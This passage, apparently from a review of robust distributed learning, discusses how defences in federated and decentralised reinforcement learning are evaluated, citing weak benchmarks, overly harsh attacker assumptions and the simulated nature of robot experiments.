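Poor testing is common in the larger field of federated learning too. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six recurring mistakes. About 30 per cent of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which training is naturally hard to disrupt, and 40 per cent used simplistic attacks. Khan and colleagues re-examined three of the defences and found that such choices had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

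Tests can also be too harsh. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) found that simple, low-overhead defences held up well against attackers as limited as those a working federated system would face. A service with millions of phones may never face an attacker who controls 30 per cent of them. High faulty fractions are more realistic in a team of 13 robots, where a single compromised robot is already 8 per cent of the team.

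All the robots and vehicles in the decentralised reinforcement learning experiments described here were simulated. Volunteers' computers have trained language models outside the laboratory, but those runs did not include controlled attacks with an undefended run for comparison. A first physical test could use just a few robots, one with a deliberately faulty transmitter, and repeat the same four runs.
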